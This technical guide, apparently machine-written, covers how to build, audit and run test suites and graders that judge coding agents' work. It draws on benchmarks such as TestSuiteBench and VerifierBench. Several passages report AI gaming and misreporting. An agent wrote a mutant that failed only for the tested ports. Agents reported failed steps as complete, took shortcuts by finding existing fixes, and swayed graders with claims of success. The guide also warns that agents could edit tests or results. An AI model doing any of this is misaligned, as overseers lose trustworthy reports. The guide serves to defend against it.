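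A person should work out a few expected results by hand, especially for the most important criteria, and confirm that at least one solution is correct. Majority voting can't replace this check, because several models can misread a criterion in the same way. The confirmed solution can then serve as the starting point for mutants.

### TestSuiteBench: how many planted faults agents catch

Egashira and colleagues took their 165 applications from ProgramBench, a benchmark of 200 open-source command-line programs. The programs are mostly written in Rust, Go, C and C++, and the tests compare only inputs and outputs. The median application has about 7,000 lines of code, a specification of 5,635 words in 23 sections, 679 reference test functions and 67 mutants.

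#### How the researchers made the mutants

The researchers wanted each mutant to break one requirement and nothing else. They built them in four steps:

1. Link each section of the specification to the reference tests that check it, and choose up to six target tests per section. No test serves as the target for two sections.
2. Have an agent change the reference program so that the target test fails and all others still pass.
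3. Keep the best three of the six mutants for each section, and have an agent repair those that also fail other tests.
4. Drop any mutant that passes its target test or fails more than 20% of the other tests.

The first step uses optimisation to select as many pairs of section and test as the limits allow. Among the largest selections, it takes the one with the lowest total of d(t), where d(t) is the number of sections linked to test t. This favours tests that concern a single section.

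The third and fourth steps raised the share of mutants that fail only their target test from 32.4% to 73.0%. On average, a finished mutant fails 0.17% of the other tests.

An agent could cheat by writing a mutant that misbehaves only for the exact input in the target test, which an independently written suite would be unlikely to catch. This happened with Skeema, a tool that manages database schemas. Its settings can give a port both in the host name and separately, and the one in the host name should take precedence. Without further instructions, the agent wrote a mutant that got this wrong only for ports 3307 and 3308, which the test used. The researchers therefore told the agent to change the underlying rule, and the resulting mutant always uses the separate port.

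#### Results for six models

The agents received the specification but had no source code or network access, and they had up to six hours for each application. They could use any testing tool, but all the suites the researchers saw used pytest. In a separate task, the same agents wrote the program itself from the specification.

| Model | Valid tests | Mutants caught | Reference tests its own programs passed | Minutes per suite | Cost per suite |
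|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% | 37.0 | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% | 12.4 | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% | 9.3 | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% | 8.2 | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% | 19.0 | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% | 4.0 | $0.03 |

The share of valid tests in a suite is a poor predictor of how many faults the suite catches. About 94% of the tests from both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were valid, but Astra's suites caught 12 percentage points more of the mutants. A team that checks its suite only against a known solution would see little difference between the two models.

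Even 96.1% validity is too low if a single failed test is enough to reject the candidate. If mistakes were independent, a suite of ten tests would have a 33% chance of containing at least one invalid test. Egashira and colleagues had a reference program, so they could discard invalid tests before scoring.

**Suite size.** All six models tended to write fewer tests than the reference suites contain. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 80% fewer and Opus 5 wrote 9% fewer. Larger suites generally caught more mutants, but size can't be the whole explanation, since Opus 5 wrote nearly as many tests as the reference suites contain and still missed 44.5% of the mutants.

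**Input combinations.** Besides the ignored file path, the researchers describe a fault in cmatrix, which fills a terminal with falling characters. The mutant crashed whenever a user chose `-B`, the option that makes all the characters bold. Opus 5 ran the program with `-B` and caught the fault. GPT-5.6 Sol's closest test used `-b`, which makes only some characters bold. The pairwise suite for `load_settings` had the same weakness, because it tried every source but never all three together.

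Both models' test suites tended to catch fewer mutants when the specification had more sections, with a correlation of −0.42 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.16 for Opus 5. This gives some reason to have the test writer handle one criterion at a time, though the researchers didn't test that.

At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 31.3% of the mutants for $0.45 per suite, and at its highest setting it caught 46.5% for $2.40. GPT-6 Astra caught more at its default setting for slightly less money.

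The researchers also compared the suites of Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash on all 12,130 mutants. All three suites caught the same 25% of the mutants and missed the same 41%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini each caught more than 200 mutants that the other two suites missed, so a weaker model's suite can still catch some extra faults. But adding more suites would leave most of the missed mutants uncaught, and a team will probably gain more by writing tests for its own surviving mutants.

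These mutants break one requirement each, while a real candidate may have several faults. If a suite had an independent 55.5% chance of catching each fault, it would accept a candidate with three faults only 9% of the time. Real faults often occur together in a part of the program that the tests don't cover, so the true figure would be higher. The benchmark also treats the reference program as correct, including any bugs the researchers missed.

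### Weak assertions and mocks

Some weaknesses are visible without running anything. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, sorted the assertions in test files that five models wrote while solving SWE-bench Verified tasks:

| Kind of assertion | Example | Share, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | `assert output == expected` | 51.5–59.7% |
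| Property | `assert key in mapping` | 17.1–22.5% |
| Existence, type or truth | `assert x is not None` | 14.9–19.8% |
| Range, close match or expected exception | `assert 0 <= score <= 1` | 3.5–9.2% |

Property and existence checks together made up 36% to 39% of each model's assertions. These checks are harmless alongside an exact check, but many wrong programs pass them. The small share in the last row suggests that these models seldom tested how a program should fail, and the third criterion for `load_settings` requires such a test.

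The files contained 44,196 statements that print a value and 8,796 assertions. Printing helps an agent that reads the output to decide what to change next, but a print statement in a verifier can't fail a candidate, which is another reason not to reuse an agent's own tests as the suite. The models date from 2025, and the agents weren't asked to write a verifier, so a dedicated prompt should produce better assertions.

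*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compares 179,732 test files from agents' pull requests with 24,941 from people's. In a random sample of the agents' files, 85.4% of assertions were "strong", meaning that they checked a specific value, comparison or exception, against 88.1% in people's files. But the analysis recognises only named methods such as `assertEqual` and labels pytest's plain `assert` "unknown". It found classifiable assertions in only 7% of people's files and 16% of agents'. The researchers say that this invalidates a direct comparison.

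The same study found that agents tried more boundary values. Zero appeared as an input in 27.7% of the sampled agent files and 11.2% of the human ones, and empty collections in 14.9% and 8.1%. The study reports no tests of −1 in either group because its analysis could not detect them. It looked for a single constant, but Python's parser represents −1 as a minus sign applied to 1.

Test files written by agents also had more signs of unstable tests, such as random numbers and file access, averaging 0.41 per file in the sample compared with 0.30 in files written by people. These signs don't prove that a test is unstable. The tests for `load_settings` open files too, but in a fresh folder each time. Only repeated runs can show whether a test is unstable, and the study reports no results from them.

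#### Mocks that hide faults

A mock can make a test too strict, as the `json.load` example showed. It can also make a test too lenient, because the test passes whenever the mock behaves as expected, even if the real component doesn't. One test in MLflow, a machine-learning tool, replaces an evaluation function with a mock and checks only that the program called it once, so the test would pass even if the program discarded the result.

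Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, looked at 1.25 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 repositories. Coding agents added mocks in 36% of their commits that changed tests, compared with 26% for other commits that changed tests. In Python projects, the figure for agents was 37%.

Much of that gap comes from differences between projects. Hora and Robbes also compared agents with other authors in the same repository. In 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the median shares were 27% for agents and 24% for other authors, a negligible effect (Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.002). In 179 repositories with more agent commits, the medians were 36% and 28%, a small effect (0.252). Some of the "other" commits may also contain AI-written code not credited in the commit's list of authors. The study counted mocks without judging whether the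 tests needed them, so it can't answer the question in its title.

In a verifier, what the mocks replace matters more than how many there are. Mocking a payment service or the system clock is reasonable, because the candidate doesn't supply them. But if a mock replaces part of the candidate, the test no longer checks that part. To find such mocks, the suite's author can break the replaced function in the known solution and rerun the suite. If every test still passes, the mock is hiding the fault.

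### VerifierBench's six-check audit

Yin and colleagues had to check existing verifiers before they could use them to grade new ones. Their audit, called Verifier4Verifier, examines the verifier together with the collection of right and wrong solutions used to test it. A team can apply the same six checks to a pytest suite:

| Check | In VerifierBench | For a pytest suite |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Run the verifier on every solution and compare the verdict with the label | Write down the expected verdict before each run |
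| Repeatability | Run it again from the same starting state | Repeat the runs on right and wrong programs |
| Provenance | Link each verdict to the exact solution and version of the verifier | Store a hash of the program and of the suite with the result |
| Consistent labels | Solutions that look identical to the verifier can't have opposite labels | If two programs differ only in something that the tests can't see, mark that criterion "unchecked" |
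| Trivial verifiers | The solutions must expose a verifier that accepts everything, rejects everything or accepts only the reference | Keep at least one wrong program, one known solution and one valid alternative |
| Mutation | Change one condition in the verifier and see whether any verdict changes | Delete one test at a time and see whether a wrong program now passes |

The mutation check plants faults in the verifier, rather than in the program, to show whether the collection of wrong programs is large enough. The eleven tests for `load_settings` come from seven functions. Deleting any one of five of these functions lets at least one of the five wrong programs pass. But if somebody deleted `test_false_override_still_wins` or `test_edited_result_does_not_reach_next_call`, all five programs would still fail. The collection therefore needs two more programs: one that skips an override of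 `False`, and one that returns the same cached list on every call.

The audit excluded 45 of 267 tasks, 35 of them because of the Terminal-Bench program that counted skipped tests as passes. One task's test checked that a web page raised no alert, and it passed even if the browser failed to start. Another task's tests gave different verdicts on the same solution. Five tasks had an answer key that contradicted the documented default arguments. In three SWE-bench tasks, the program that read pytest's output mistook the characters `<-` for a test result, and a report with no tests received full marks.

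For the remaining 222 tasks, the researchers made 1,410 changes to the verifiers, and the solutions exposed every one. But a verifier and a label can agree and both be wrong. When a verifier and a label disagreed, the researchers went back to the task's wording. *Veritas* similarly requires a person to decide whether the solution or the verifier is at fault for each mismatch, and doesn't let anyone simply drop one.

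### What reviewers can and cannot find

Human review is slow. At five minutes per test, reviewing the eleven tests for `load_settings` takes about an hour, and reviewing the median reference suite in TestSuiteBench takes 57 hours. Careful reviewers also miss faulty tests. *Veritas* cites a study that found tests accepting wrong patches in 26 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, a year after OpenAI's reviewers had approved those tasks.

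Models are cheaper than human reviewers but less reliable. Chen and colleagues built an agent to review the tasks in *SWE-Universe*. It reads each task's description, environment and tests, then judges whether the task is good enough to use. It agreed with human labels 78.7% of the time, but that figure doesn't show whether it tends to approve bad tasks or reject good ones. If four out of five tasks were good, a reviewer that approved everything would score 80%.

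A model reviewer is more useful when it has to supply evidence. *Veritas* had a model examine about 43,000 lines of code that grade 82 tasks in another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. The model reported 723 suspected defects, nearly all citing code that existed. A second model then tried to refute each report, with any doubt counting against the report, and 158 survived. Most of the rejected reports had exaggerated a problem or mistaken a design choice for a fault.

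The researchers next turned 70 reports into concrete solutions and ran them. They confirmed 36 reports and refuted 2. In one confirmed type of defect, a wrong solution gets full marks because the grader compares totals without checking the individual records. One run failed for technical reasons, and the other 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks in the researchers' environment. A team that wants to test a reviewer's suspicions this way therefore first needs a known solution that gets full marks in its own environment.

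## Running the suite and reading its results

A suite that worked on its author's machine can misjudge a candidate if it later runs with a different library version, on a slower processor or on a different date. Every candidate should therefore run under the conditions in which the author checked the suite.

### The same conditions for every candidate

Han and colleagues run each task in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software. Their program restores a clean copy of the repository at a fixed commit, installs the dependencies listed in the project's files, and limits processors, memory and time. It also deletes any skill files already in the repository, because an agent meant to work without a skill might otherwise find one.

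For `load_settings`, one command can set most of these conditions:

```bash
docker run --rm --network none --cpus 2 --memory 4g \
  -e PYTHONHASHSEED=0 -e TZ=UTC \
  -v "$PWD/candidate-copy:/work" -v "$PWD/tests:/tests:ro" \
  -v "$PWD/results:/results" -w /work grader:1.4 \
  timeout 600 python -m pytest /tests --junitxml=/results/report.xml
```

Docker's `--network none` option cuts off the container's network access, so the verdict can't depend on whether a website is working. Everything the tests need must already be in the image, the stored set of files from which Docker starts the container. An image name such as `grader:1.4` can later refer to different files, so identifying the image by its digest, a checksum of its contents, is safer.

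`PYTHONHASHSEED=0` fixes the order in which Python iterates over a set of strings, which otherwise changes between runs. Suppose a criterion requires hosts in their original order, and a candidate removes duplicates with `list(set(hosts))`. With two hosts, it returns the right order about half the time. A fixed seed gives this candidate the same verdict on every run, but that verdict may be a pass. Running the suite with several fixed seeds, and requiring a pass with each, keeps the verdict repeatable and makes the suite much more likely to catch the fault. Tests that draw random numbers also need seeds, set separately for Python's `random` module and NumPy.

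`TZ=UTC` sets the time zone but doesn't fix the time. A test that computes tomorrow's date and then calls the program can fail if midnight falls between the two steps. A library such as freezegun can freeze the time inside the test's Python process, but a program that the test starts as a separate process needs another way to receive the date, such as an argument.

The time limit stops programs that never finish, but a slow machine can also trigger it. Han and colleagues score a run as zero if it exceeds the limit. Only nine of their 3,920 pairs of runs included a timeout, and leaving those pairs out changed the average difference by 0.02 points. Setting the limit to several times what a known solution needs should keep timeouts rare.

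Some failures have nothing to do with the candidate. Han and colleagues repeated any run that had an infrastructure failure, such as a lost container, until it finished without one. *REAP* (2026), a method for building benchmarks from everyday use of a coding agent, runs each test three times on the code before a change, because a temporary failure can make an unrelated test appear to detect the change. A team should decide in advance which errors justify a rerun, because rerunning every candidate that fails gives faulty ones extra chances to pass an unstable test.

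*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) records an error that occurs before a test starts as unknown instead of failed, though the candidate may still be the cause. One agent repairing pytest itself deleted the return value of a function that pytest uses at startup, so all four checks came back unknown. After Gao restored the return value, the checks ran, and the one for the reported bug failed. Running a known solution in the same container helps find the cause. If that solution runs normally, the candidate is probably at fault.

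### Keeping the tests out of the agent's reach

An agent that sees a test can keep changing its program until the test passes. The pass then says less about inputs that the test doesn't cover. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, describe an experiment that measured this on 449 tasks. Two models' patches first ran against generated tests, and the models then revised their patches using the results. Hidden tests checked the patches before and after:

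| Model | Stage | Passed the generated tests | Of these, failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before revision | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | Before revision | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision gave each model 22 more passes on the generated tests, but only 8 more patches from one model and 9 more from the other passed both sets of tests. Both models are old, so the effect may be larger or smaller for current ones.

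An agent can still have some tests to work with, as long as different tests decide the verdict. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) often supplies public tests and grades with hidden ones. In one task, Claude Fable 5.1 built a program that lays out web pages. The program passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. Two public tests covered such elements, compared with 22 hidden ones. The agents' own reports were little help in finding such mistakes. Steps that agents reported as complete without mentioning a problem failed the hidden checks 57% of the time.

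Agents should not be able to change the tests, the program that runs them or the file that records the result. Otherwise an agent could change the verdict, deliberately or by accident, without improving its work. Zeng and colleagues copy the finished work into a separate container and rebuild it there from source. The agent's code runs under an account that can't read the expected results or write the score.

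The Docker command above gives less protection, because the candidate's code runs in the same process as pytest and can write to the results folder. That may be acceptable when a person will review the patch anyway, but it is too weak for training, where a model has many chances to find anything that raises its score.

### Turning test output into a verdict

pytest reports the result of each test, and another program often turns that report into a verdict. Among the faults that Yin and colleagues found in such programs, counting skipped tests as passes affected 35 of the 37 Terminal-Bench tasks they examined, and it shows in the recorded output for 190 different solutions.

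SWE-bench gave full credit to a report with no tests, which let a patch that did nothing pass. This fault comes from scoring by pass ratio. With no tests, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so the program needs a rule for what to return. Full marks is the worst choice, because anything that prevents the tests from running then counts as success.

Such faults can change many verdicts. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which repairing the program that reads the test output, without changing the tests or patches, changed the outcome for 64 patches in SWE-bench Lite and 79 in SWE-bench Verified. These are two overlapping parts of SWE-bench.

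It is safer to read pytest's structured report than to search its printed text. This function also compares the tests that ran with a list of those that should have run:

```python
import xml.etree.ElementTree as ET

def verdict(report, expected):
    """Pass only if every expected test ran and passed."""
    ran = set()
    for case in ET.parse(report).iter("testcase"):
        for problem in ("failure", "error", "skipped"):
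            if case.find(problem) is not None:
                return False
        ran.add(case.get("name"))
    return len(expected) > 0 and ran == expected
```

In the final suite for `load_settings`, `expected` holds eleven test names, such as `test_text_port_becomes_integer[file]`. The candidate fails if a test is skipped or missing, or if the report is empty. It also fails on an import error, which is the right verdict if the agent never created `config.py`. If there is no report, the function raises an error, and the verdict should stay unknown until somebody finds the cause. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the test names, individual results and logs, which make such causes easier to find.

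A test can pass, and the pass can be recorded correctly, even though the patch is wrong. Gao describes a Django test that writes some text to a mock output, calls `flush` to send it on at once, writes again, and then checks that the output was flushed. One model's patch flushed after every write, so the test passed even though the explicit `flush` call did nothing. Clearing the mock's record of calls just before the explicit call exposes the fault. The patch also crashed on outputs with no `flush` method, which had worked before.

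### One verdict or a pass ratio

An all-or-nothing verdict passes a candidate only if every test passes. A pass ratio gives partial credit, but it gives each criterion a weight that depends on how many tests the test writer happened to produce. The eleven tests for `load_settings` include five for precedence, three for text ports, one for missing files and two for shared state. Three candidates that each break a single criterion get very different scores:

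| Candidate's fault | Tests passed | Pass ratio | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats a missing file as an empty one | 10 of 11 | 91% | 3 of 4 |
| Leaves text ports as text | 8 of 11 | 73% | 3 of 4 |
| Reverses the order of precedence | 6 of 11 | 55% | 3 of 4 |

The agent that put four workflow files in the wrong folder failed 14 of 16 checks because of that one mistake. Its pass ratio was 12.5%, compared with 100% when it worked without the skill. The same kind of mistake on three of ten requirements caused the skill's entire loss of 22.8 points with Claude Haiku 4.5. The score doesn't measure whether the files' contents were right.

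Scoring by criterion keeps criteria with more tests from counting more. A criterion is met only if all its tests pass, and the criterion numbers in the docstrings make it easy to group the tests automatically. The misplaced files would still make several criteria fail at once, so somebody has to read the failures to see that they share a cause.

Partial credit can reveal differences that don't show up in all-or-nothing scoring. Tasks in *Multi-step SWE* have 5 to 15 steps, and an attempt solves a task only if it passes every step. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved similar shares of the tasks (18.5% and 17.8%), but Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the individual steps and Fable 5.1 passed 49.1%. The share of tasks solved is more relevant to someone who needs the whole job done.

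A bad test also distorts a pass ratio less than an all-or-nothing score. If one of eleven tests fails every program, no candidate can get an all-or-nothing pass. With a pass ratio, each candidate loses the same nine or so percentage points, which cancel out when agents are compared.

A team deciding whether to accept an agent's work should use the all-or-nothing verdict and list the criteria that failed. When comparing agents, it should report both measures.

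### What SWE-Skills-Bench found

Han and colleagues used pass ratios to find out whether skills help coding agents. They tested 98 skills on ten requirements each, with four combinations of model and harness. Each combination attempted every requirement once with the skill and once without. The average pass ratio was 76.6% without skills and 76.9% with them.

For each skill, the researchers averaged its ten differences in pass ratio and calculated how often an average at least that far from zero would appear if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. They counted an effect as significant if this probability was below 5%. By that standard, 92 of the 98 skills had no significant effect, four helped and two did harm.

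With 98 skills and a 5% threshold, chance could produce up to about five significant results, so six is not many. Two of the six have much better support than the rest. A skill for Viper, a configuration library, raised the pass ratio by 17.7 points and helped in all four combinations. One for Python's `asyncio` lowered it by 17.0 points, with similar losses in all four. A skill for the FastAPI web framework raised the pass ratio by 3.2 points on average, but the ratio fell slightly in two of the four combinations.

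Nobody had audited the generated suites, which limits what the results can show. In 1,313 of the 3,920 pairs, both runs passed every check. In another 1,398, more than half of the pairs with any failure, both runs failed exactly the same checks. The agents may have been unable to do the work with or without the skill. An invalid test would also produce this result, because it fails every candidate, and so would a vague criterion that the agent interpreted differently from the test writer in both runs.

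If many of those checks are invalid, the agents did better than 76.6%, and the skills had less room to help. Each requirement has eight runs, two for each combination. Checks that all eight runs failed would be a good place to start an audit. Running those checks against a known solution would show which are impossible to pass.

Han and colleagues also wrote the requirements from the skills, so a suite may favour the method that its skill recommends. The agent used the Viper library in all 40 runs with the Viper skill, compared with 20 of the 40 runs without it. In many of the other runs, the agent wrote its own configuration code, which passed the agent's own tests but failed the suite. Some of that code had real faults, such as wrong precedence. If any of the checks required Viper where the task left the choice open, part of the 17.7 points would come from the tests.

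The average result is more reliable, because errors in the suites would have to be very large, or work against the skills in particular, to shrink a substantial average benefit to 0.3 points.

### How errors shrink a difference

For all-or-nothing verdicts, it is possible to calculate how much a verifier's errors hide. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, and q the share that the verifier passes. The verifier passes some correct candidates and, wrongly, some faulty ones:

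q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

q = (1 − TNR) + p × (TPR + TNR − 1)

Now compare two conditions, such as work with and without a skill, and suppose the verifier has the same error rates in both. The term 1 − TNR then cancels:

q₁ − q₀ = (p₁ − p₀) × (TPR + TNR − 1)

The verifiers that GPT-6-astra wrote for VerifierBench accepted 67.4% of correct solutions and rejected 94.6% of wrong ones. Error rates like these multiply the true difference between two agents' success rates by 0.674 + 0.946 − 1 = 0.62, so a 10-point difference is measured as 6.2 points. Detecting the smaller difference takes roughly two and a half times as many tasks.

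The factor is the VerifierBench score divided by 100. A verifier that gives every candidate the same verdict has a factor of zero, so it hides any difference between conditions. If the factor were negative, the worse condition would appear better.

The calculation fails if the error rates depend on the condition. Suppose half the candidates are correct both with and without a skill, but the skill leads agents to a less common design, and the share of correct candidates that the suite accepts falls by 10 points. The skill then appears to lower the pass rate by 5 points, although it did no harm. Before trusting a small difference, a team should examine some failures from each condition and count how many are unfair.

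### How much a pass is worth

Someone who accepts patches needs to know how likely it is that a passed patch is correct. That depends on the error rates and also on how many candidates were correct to begin with:

share of passes that are correct = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR))

With GPT-6-astra's rates, 1,000 candidates would divide like this:

| Correct candidates | Correct and passed | Wrong and passed | Passes that are correct | Failures that are correct |
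|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 337 | 27 | 93% | 26% |
| 200 (20%) | 135 | 43 | 76% | 8% |

The same suite is therefore less trustworthy when it judges a weaker agent or a harder task. Both percentages in the "Passes" column may be too high, because the wrong solutions in VerifierBench are mostly deliberate alterations, and real agents' mistakes can look more plausible. If the suite rejected only 80% of wrong candidates, they would fall to 77% and 46%.

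Discarding suites that reject every solution makes comparisons between agents sharper, but it barely changes how likely a passing solution is to be correct, because those suites never passed anything. In one setting, GPT-6-astra's remaining suites accepted about 97% of correct solutions and rejected about 92% of wrong ones. At those rates, a 10-point difference between two agents in the share of correct solutions would appear as an 8.9-point difference in pass rate. A passing solution would still be correct about 92% of the time when half the candidates are correct, and 75% when a fifth are.

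### Choosing among several patches

When a coding agent attempts the same task several times, generated tests can help choose the best patch. In 2024, Mündler and colleagues used SWE-agent's own tests to filter its patches. This raised the share of correct patches among those kept to 47.8%, but discarded four out of five correct patches. Losing that many is acceptable if there is time for another attempt, but wasteful if each attempt is expensive.

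Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, compared tests with a model grader. They trained one model to write tests and another to read an agent's work and estimate whether it was correct. A third model made 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified:

| How they chose the patch | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Took a single attempt | 34.4% |
| Model grader | 42.8% |
| Generated tests and the project's existing tests | 43.7% |
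| Model grader and existing tests | 47.4% |
| Model grader, existing tests and generated tests | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice | 64.4% |

The combined method first keeps the patches that the grader rates highest. Among these, it keeps the ones that do best on the existing tests, then picks the patch that passes the most generated tests. The grader's rating breaks ties.

Ties were the main weakness of the generated tests. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the best-ranked correct and wrong patches. On a few tasks, up to 10% of the tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones. Still, with the combined method, five more attempts at writing tests raised the share of solved tasks from 47.6% to 49.3%, while five more attempts at the task itself raised it to 48.4%. The models are far behind those of late 2026, so the differences between methods are more informative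 than the percentages.

More recent work shows that a single suite rarely judges every patch correctly. Wu and colleagues describe *SWEPatchTest*, which has 619 tasks and 82,579 patches. With the best method, the generated tests failed on the original code and passed with the developers' fix on 59.3% of tasks. They also judged every sampled patch correctly on only 9.2% of tasks. That standard is harsh, because one misjudged patch is enough to fail a task. The labels also come from the benchmarks' own tests, which have errors too.

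Rejecting wrong patches leads to more repaired bugs only if there is a correct patch to take their place. Wu and colleagues cite Opad, an older tool that looks for crashes and memory errors. It rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches, but adding it to a repair system fixed only one more bug.

### Rewards for training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely. If a suite's errors had nothing to do with what the model did, they would mainly weaken the reward signal, by the same factor of TPR + TNR − 1. But when the model happens upon something that the suite wrongly accepts, it learns to do that more often, and the suite's true negative rate falls. A rate measured before training can therefore be much higher than the later rate.

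A suite that rejects every attempt gives them all the same reward, so the model learns nothing about which was better, and the computation is wasted. Alibaba's Qwen Team found signs of this in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Tasks that their model never solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions.

The researchers built an agent that inspects each task, its environment and its tests, and used it to filter out training tasks whose instructions were unclear or didn't match the tests. A Qwen model trained on the remaining tasks did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro, and about as well on SWE-bench Verified. The agent was better at recognising unclear instructions than mismatched tests, because finding a mismatch requires working out what the tests check.

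Tests of the final code can't show how the agent produced it. Some agents found an existing fix instead of working one out, and their patches passed. The Qwen researchers added a monitor that looks for such shortcuts in the record of the agent's actions. With the monitor and the task filter, the rate of tasks solved through shortcuts on three versions of SWE-bench fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the rate solved legitimately rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

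### Model graders and rubrics

A model grader reads a candidate and judges it, often without running any code. It can work without a suitable container and can assess qualities that are hard to test, such as whether code is easy to maintain.

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, measured how well an LLM can predict test results without running the project. Claude Opus 4.5 could explore the repository and read the tests and the developers' fix. On 200 patches, half of them correct, its predictions matched the actual test results 87% of the time. This rose to 93% when it had to state its assumptions and trace what each test would do. Comparing only the text of the patch with the developers' fix gave 73% agreement.

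The grader's remaining errors came from not running the code. It sometimes failed to follow a path through the program, guessed what an outside library did from its function names, or noticed a difference and wrongly dismissed it. In a Django example, one patch called `format`. Without the detailed instructions, the grader assumed this was Python's standard function, but Django had defined its own `format` in the same file, and the patch crashed, which running one test would have revealed.

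The 93% can't be compared directly with the figures for GPT-6-astra's test suites, because the grader saw the developers' tests and fix and GPT-6-astra saw neither. A team that has both should normally run the tests, and use a grader only where setting up the environment would take too much work. Ugare and Chandra measured the grader's agreement with the tests, so a grader with a perfect score would repeat the tests' mistakes.

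An agent's comments on its work can also sway model graders. Jain and colleagues found that their grader gave heavy weight to these comments, and in one case it approved a wrong patch after the agent had announced that the fix worked. However, hiding the whole record of the agent's work made the grader worse, lowering the share of tasks solved from 42.8% to 37.6%, so the record must also contain useful evidence. Removing only the comments lowered the share to 41.4%. A team can therefore show the grader the commands and their results without the agent's claims of success.

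A rubric divides the judgement into separate written questions, each with its own score. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen researchers use rubrics for websites, where tests can't determine whether a page looks right. The questions cover functionality, visual quality, layout and ease of use. A grader that only reads the source code can give longer code a higher score just for its length, so the researchers also have an agent open the site in a browser and try it.

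The best argument for combining tests, model graders and expert review is that they have different weaknesses. The Qwen researchers describe tests as cheap and fairly hard to exploit, but able to check only a small part of what the user wants. They consider model graders closer to the user's intention but easier to exploit, and expert review reliable but too expensive to use on everything.

How to combine tests with a grader depends on the decision. When an agent has produced several patches, tests can rank most of them and a grader can break ties, as in *R2E-Gym*. For criteria that the author marked "unchecked", a grader can answer one rubric question per criterion, as long as its answers appear separately from the test results.

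Requiring a single candidate to pass both the suite and a grader would often make the decision to accept or reject it less reliable, because generated suites are usually too strict already. If the suite accepts 67.4% of correct candidates, the grader accepts 90%, and their errors are independent, both will accept only 61% of them.

The grader is more useful for reviewing failures. In the example with 500 correct candidates out of 1,000, about a quarter of the candidates that failed were correct, so review could recover many correct solutions. For each failed test, the grader should quote the sentence in the task that requires the result, or report that there isn't one. A person can then decide whether the test was unfair, and anyone who changes it must rerun the suite on all the candidates. A person should also review a random sample of the passes, because reviewing only the failures can't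 reveal false acceptances.
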